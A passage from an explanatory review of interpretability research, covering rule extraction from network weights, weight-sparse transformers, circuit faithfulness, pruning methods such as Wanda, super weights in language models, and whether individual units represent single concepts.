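On the splice-junction data, the number of rules fell by half even though the number of remaining weights nearly doubled. Huynh used C4.5 to learn those rules from the hidden units' activations, so extra weights did not directly make them longer. The result suggests that the assumption that units are either on or off can matter as much as the sizes of the weights. On a fifth data set, the penalty reduced both accuracy and the number of rules, and Huynh considered the method ineffective there.

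### Language models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied sparse weights to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained small models on Python code to predict the next token, a word or similarly short piece of text. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights they kept from all of them to the final number, which they usually reached halfway through training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

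This procedure uses the large-weight heuristic thousands of times during training instead of once at the end. As in Fu's method, the remaining weights can adjust after each cut.

To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text about equally well.

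The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. In effect, the circuit implements the rule IF the string opened with a double quotation mark THEN close it with one, and it does the same for single marks.

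Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, which Gao and colleagues think is few enough to understand the circuit without looking at examples of the task. They are less hopeful about the circuit that counts nested brackets, whose main components have 283 connections. That circuit also stores the nesting depth in the size of an activation, so a rule with only on/off conditions can't fully describe it.

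### What sparsity costs

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable dense models. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes both problems as unsolved.

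Even a sparse model can yield a wrong explanation if the extraction is faulty. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did. Drori then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task, giving the word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned this task.

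Another test used sentences with two names in which the next word should be "him" or "her". When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits relied on a shortcut that worked only on the examples used to find them, in which the two people always had different genders. Drori removed units by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori blames the circuit search for these failures and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

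Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits and examined one weight at a time:

1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed.
2. A language model wrote a short program to describe those places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. They restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. A good description recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second.
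4. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. Some of these may have a clear role that the short programs can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

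### Does a readable network explain an ordinary one?

One objection is that a network trained to be readable is a different network. A bank that wants to know why its existing network refuses certain loans could train a second one that is equally accurate but decides by other rules. In the example with two identical inputs, networks with weights of 3 and 3 and of 6 and 0 agree on all the data but may disagree once x1 and x2 differ.

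In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give evidence that the difference can be large. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer can be active at a time. Descriptions of its units predicted with 87% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. They then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense unit mixed the roles of about 150 sparse units, so rules for the sparse units would not apply to individual dense units.

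One reply is to use the readable network itself, so that the rules describe the network that makes the decisions. This works well if the readable network is about as good as the ordinary one. On splice junctions, GDS did not reduce accuracy, and a bank could reasonably accept a similar result for loans. The approach works much less well for language models. Gao and colleagues think their sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones because they need so much computation. One of the researchers calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

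OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of that work, proposes two next steps: training readable models more efficiently, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model, in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test.

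There is also some evidence that sparse and dense models can share a mechanism. The bracket-counting circuit averages over all earlier tokens, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The sparse model did make such errors, and so did dense models of similar ability.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to replace a weight matrix in an already trained dense model with two sparse matrices whose product is nearly the same. For example, if four inputs each have a weight of 2 to each of four outputs, all 16 weights are equal and can't be ranked by size. An intermediate unit that adds up the inputs and passes twice the sum to every output does the same job with eight connections. The method chooses the sparse matrices to keep the outputs close to the originals on activations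 from real text, and doesn't try to match every weight equally well.

Yan and colleagues tested this method on models with up to 27 billion weights. It matched the dense models as closely as rival methods did, with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. Most of these tests replaced a single matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, they had to retrain the remaining weights because small errors in each matrix can add up.

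## Does weight size identify what matters in deep networks and language models?

Developers usually train deep networks for accuracy, not readability, so the weights are dense and the important ones don't necessarily stand out. Researchers have tested whether weight size is still a useful guide by extracting rules from such networks and by deleting small weights to see how much the network changes.

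### Rules for one layer at a time

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* applies M-of-N rules to networks that process images by using the same small set of weights on every patch. Its method doesn't trace an answer back to the pixels. It describes a hidden unit in terms of the units that feed directly into it:

1. Pick the activation level that best separates the network's different answers, and count the unit as on above that level.
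2. Pick a level for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, so that it best separates "on" from "off". An input with a positive weight gives the condition "above its level", and one with a negative weight gives the opposite condition.
3. Sort the conditions by the magnitude of their weights.
4. For every N, take the top N conditions and test every rule of the form "at least M of these N" on a set of examples.
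5. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, so it measures fidelity. The complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many conditions the rule would need if written out as conjunctive rules:

complexity = log(M × number of ways to choose M of N) / log(highest possible value)

As in template matching, sorting by weight makes the search feasible. A unit that looks at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels has 25 inputs, which allow about 419 million M-of-N rules even after the signs have settled the direction of each condition. Only 325 of these use the top N inputs for some N. For one such unit, in a network that recognises clothing, the method found three rules as β increased:

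| Rule | Conditions if written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| A single condition | 1 | 0 | 13% |

(The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions. It also gives an error of 0.013% for a last layer where its table shows an accuracy of 98.7%.)

Ranking inputs by weight size leads to the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can occur in every combination, but it may not if they are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Suppose a unit has weights of 5, 5 and 4 on inputs x1, x2 and x3, its threshold is 11, and x2 always equals x1. The unit is on exactly when x1 and x3 are true. The search tries x1, then x1 with x2, then all three, so it never tests x1 with x3 alone and produces a rule with an unnecessary third condition.

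### Which layers have simple rules?

The main test used networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. Rules for the first two layers were moderately accurate. In a network with hyperbolic tangent activations, simplifying the second layer's rules from a complexity of 0.18 to 0.048 raised their error only from 6.6% to 8.4%. A network with ReLU activations reached similar minimum errors but needed more complex rules. The researchers suggest that its units have more inputs that are slightly relevant, because ReLU activations don't level off.

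Rules for the third layer were much worse at every level of complexity. The paper attributes this to many inputs that are individually too weak to include in a rule but together have a significant effect on the unit. This is the same problem of small weights adding up that was described earlier, but in a trained deep network. According to the paper, a more thorough search might find better rules.

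The output layer was the most promising. The table shows results for three datasets, first without a penalty on complexity and then with a small one:

| Dataset | Complexity without penalty | Accuracy without | Complexity with penalty | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the network. These figures look better than they are, because each output unit stands for one class and is off most of the time. A rule that always predicts "off" would agree with a typical output unit in about 90% of cases for the ten digits and about 97.5% for the 40 people in the face data. For another digit network, whose first three layers had learned without labels, the method found no accurate rules for the output layer at any complexity.

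Each test also used the real activations of the previous layer as inputs. If someone chained the rules from pixels to answer, errors in one layer would carry over into the next. In another experiment, the researchers slightly altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. The rules classified 376 correctly. The researchers see this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means that the rules failed to describe the network in at least 376 cases.

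### Exact rules from a small deep network

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules avoids these errors by keeping track of a ReLU unit's exact output, not just whether it is on. It requires inputs that are categories, such as colour or size, and each case has exactly one value per category. One of their examples is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has two hidden units:

| Unit | Red | Yellow | Small | Medium | Big | Threshold |
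|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| n2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In n2, being yellow lowers the sum by 1, even though its weight of 2 looks like evidence of ripeness, because a tomato that isn't yellow must be red, which adds 3. NN2Rules therefore subtracts the lowest weight in each category from the others and adjusts the threshold. This leaves n2 with weights of 1 each for red, medium and big, and a threshold of 1. The output is on when the activations of n1 and n2 add up to more than 1, which gives the rule IF the tomato is red AND it is medium or big THEN it is ripe.

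To find such rules, the program goes through the categories in a fixed order and tries the value with the largest weight first. It stops adding conditions once the remaining categories can't change the result. Starting with the largest weight only sets the search order. The program tries the smaller weights afterwards and checks every rule against the threshold, so a misleading weight can't produce a false rule.

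The price of the perfect fidelity mentioned earlier is that the full list of rules can be very long. Lal and Mithal tested networks with hidden layers of only six and three units. They also made a shorter list of the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Data | All rules | Shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
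| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For the nursery data, dropping 38 rules hardly reduced overall fidelity, but the shortened list matched only about half of the network's mistakes. The rule lists are long partly because the fixed order of categories splits some simple rules into several longer ones. Even so, a method that needs 12,802 rules for nine hidden units is unlikely to give readable results for a language model.

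### Rules that are more accurate than their network

*Rule Extraction in Trained Feedforward Deep Neural Networks* (Negro and Pons, 2024) introduced COLOSSUS, a method that compares patterns of weights. For each layer, it calculates the cosine of the angle between the list of the units' weighted sums and the list of weights from one input to those units. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the input is "critical". The signs of the weights then determine a logical formula for each class.

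On data about three types of Italian wine, the rules from COLOSSUS were 97% accurate and the network was 92% accurate. But the weights contributed little to those rules. Of 13 chemical measurements, COLOSSUS identified only proline, an amino acid, as critical. The method requires at least four measurements here, so it added the three with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied their values are. It then set the limits in the rules to the lowest and highest values of these four measurements within each type of wine. For example, proline had to be between 680 and 1,680 for one type and between 278 and 985 for another.

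Even the choice of proline may not reflect the size of its weights. The weighted sums multiply each weight by its input's value, and proline values run into the hundreds, whereas flavonoids, one of the added measurements, never exceed 5.08. If the network received these raw values, proline could dominate the sums and pass the test with fairly small weights.

The breast cancer data has 30 measurements per tumour. The formulas for benign and malignant tumours were identical and listed the same 16 measurements. Negro and Pons explain that this task can also be seen as a prediction problem, for which the method gives one set of rules for both classes. But identical formulas can't tell the classes apart, so the difference again comes from ranges in the data, such as a mean radius between 6.98 and 17.85 for one class and between 10.95 and 28.11 for the other.

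Many tumours fit both ranges, so COLOSSUS uses a distance to choose between the classes. The paper gives it as

distance = (v − lowest) + (highest − v)

where v is one measurement of the tumour, and the limits are those of the class for another measurement. But v cancels out, which leaves highest − lowest. As printed, the formula gives the same answer for every tumour that fits both classes, whatever its measurements are.

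The rules were 95% accurate on the wine data and the network 99%. If both figures refer to the same cases, the rules and the network disagree on at least 4% of them, because the network is right on at least that many where the rules are wrong. Both experiments compared the rules only with the true classes, not with the network's answers. More importantly, a network that used the same measurements in a completely different way would lead to the same ranges and therefore much the same rules. The rules' accuracy shows that the ranges separate the classes well, but it is almost no evidence of how the network separates them.

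*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, July 2026) leaves a similar gap. It uses a pedagogical method to extract 14 rules from another network trained on the breast cancer data. The network was 94% accurate, the 14 rules were 89% accurate, and a selected set of four rules was 92% accurate. The paper carefully defines fidelity but doesn't report it, and selecting rules for accuracy doesn't necessarily make them more faithful to the network.

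### Removing small weights from language models

Pruning tests the assumption behind the large-weight heuristic, though it doesn't produce rules. If small weights don't matter, removing them should barely change the model's predictions.

Weight size has been a good guide to what matters in smaller networks. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) cites a 2019 study that found pruning by size, which removes the smallest weights, remained competitive with other methods when carefully scheduled. For language models, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that pruning by size can remove 30% to 50% of the weights without retraining, but that performance collapses beyond a sharp limit.

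The usual alternative is Wanda, a method from 2023 that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of the activation it receives:

score = |weight| × typical size of the input

Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input corrects for the problem of scale in the fan example. A weight of 2 on an input of about 0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 10 scores 5. The correction matters in language models because some of their activations are consistently much larger than others, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains.

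According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), pruning by size minimises the sum of the squared weights it removes. Wanda minimises the same sum with each squared weight multiplied by the average squared value of its input. SparseGPT approximately minimises the actual average squared change in a layer's output. Wanda's and SparseGPT's objectives differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs that are always equal. Removing both weights doesn't change the output, because their contributions cancel, but Wanda's sum includes a loss for each weight. If both weights are 1, their contributions add up, and Wanda's sum is only half of the actual average squared change.

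Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared pruning by size with Wanda on three small language models. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 18 is equivalent to choosing between 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better:

| Model | Weights removed | Before pruning | After pruning by size | After pruning with Wanda |
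|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% | 410 | 303,290 | 904 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 64.2 | 93.8 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 64.2 | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 64.2 | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

Llama clearly depended on the smaller half of its weights. Wanda, which considers activations as well as weight size when choosing what to remove, avoided most of the damage from pruning. The paper says that Wanda was consistently better than pruning by size alone, but its figures for Gemma 3 show Wanda doing worse until half the weights were removed.

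Pruning by size also used a single cut-off for the whole model, while Wanda ranked the weights separately for each unit. A single cut-off can remove nearly all the weights of a unit whose weights are small, even though weight sizes in different units may not be comparable, as in the ReLU rescaling example. Part of Wanda's advantage may therefore come from ranking within units rather than from how it scores weights.

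Wanda's score can mislead too. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) points out that an extremely large activation raises the scores of all the weights attached to it, including unimportant ones.

### A few weights that a model can't lose

Some individual weights matter far more than their size suggests. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold. Removing one of these "super weights" from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, left it unable to produce meaningful text. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm, even though some were larger than the super weight.

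A super weight creates an extremely large activation early in the network, which later layers carry forward. Researchers can find the weight by running the model once and looking for spikes in the activations. The spike makes very common words such as "the" less likely, and without it the model produces far too many of them.

Subramanian and colleagues checked whether these weights depend on the text. They ran 1,000 samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights caused the largest spikes in every sample. They also set a few weights to zero in ten models. In five, they removed between one and six super weights that Yu and colleagues had located by their spikes. In the other five, they removed the two largest weights in the matrices where super weights normally occur. These are some of the results:

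| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Guessing would give about 25% on these questions. Removing Qwen's largest weights had no effect, although they have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. So a model may not need some of its largest weights. But the experiment can't show that looking for spikes works better than ranking by size, because the two kinds of removal used different models. The five models in the second group may have no super weights. The Llama-7B result is stronger evidence because it compares weights within one model.

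Other researchers have found larger components that are just as critical. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, destroyed a model's language ability by switching off three to ten units. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studied models that divide their hidden units into groups called experts and use only some of the experts for each token. Removing three of 6,144 experts made one model's output repetitive and uninformative.

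Even a weight that the model needs in order to work may be useless as a condition in a rule. A super weight's activation is about the same size whatever the prompt, so it doesn't help explain why the model answered "Paris" instead of "Rome". It resembles the earlier input that was true in 99% of cases and mainly lowered the threshold that the other inputs had to reach.

### Does one unit stand for one concept?

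A rule built from the right inputs is still hard to read if, as Craven suspected, units don't stand for single concepts. El Mekkaoui and colleagues share this doubt and suggest that rules might be better written in terms of patterns across groups of units. For deep networks, they recommend pedagogical methods instead.

Later research on image and language models seemed to confirm the doubt. One unit in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units. Many researchers therefore stopped studying individual units and trained a second network to separate the concepts.

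*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames InceptionV1's unreadable later layers on flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but with later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

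*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of unit "poles" in language models have one main job. Each unit has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative, so a unit with a different job for each could still count as clean.

In November, Anthropic published research with a related but narrower conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of cases rather than units, so a unit can still respond to unrelated things in different texts. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when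 it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A rule for this unit would have a clear THEN part, but its IF part would need two unrelated alternatives.

The older view still holds for facts, which are usually spread over many units. Shone and Dunlap typically had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong. But those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though no single unit stores them.

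### What would readable units do for weight-based rules?

If Cammarata is right, naming hidden units becomes much less of an obstacle. But a rule is clear only if all its conditions are. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of referring to a unit with one main function, then all the conditions refer to such units in 73% of three-condition rules and 35% of ten-condition rules.

Readable units also don't make weight size a better way to choose the conditions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) studies units that calculate two weighted sums, called "gate" and "up". Each unit passes the gate sum through a curve that stays close to zero for strongly negative values, then multiplies the result by the up sum. If the gate sum is 2, the curve gives about 1.8, so raising the up sum by 1 raises the activation by about 1.8. If the gate sum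 is −5, the same change has almost no effect. Each input has a weight in both sums, and how much either weight matters depends on the other inputs. The earlier proof that larger weights decide at least as many cases assumes a single sum, so it does not apply to these units.

Connections between units are also indirect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe how a unit multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers read. Suppose one unit's list is 2, −1 and 0, and a later unit reads the same three positions with weights of 3, 6 and 1. The first unit's direct effect on the second is 2 × 3 − 1 × 6 + 0 × 1 = 0, although both have large weights. Finding the inputs of a rule therefore requires combining the two lists, and even that leaves out effects that pass through other layers.

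The strongest evidence for short explanations comes from activations. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 hidden units available for each token in each layer of a model with 35 billion weights. The model's error in predicting text rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many units 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token increased about twentyfold.

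*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unknown how far these findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are not public. Even in Goodfire's favourable case, a rule listing every unit the model needed for one token would have 320 conditions per layer.
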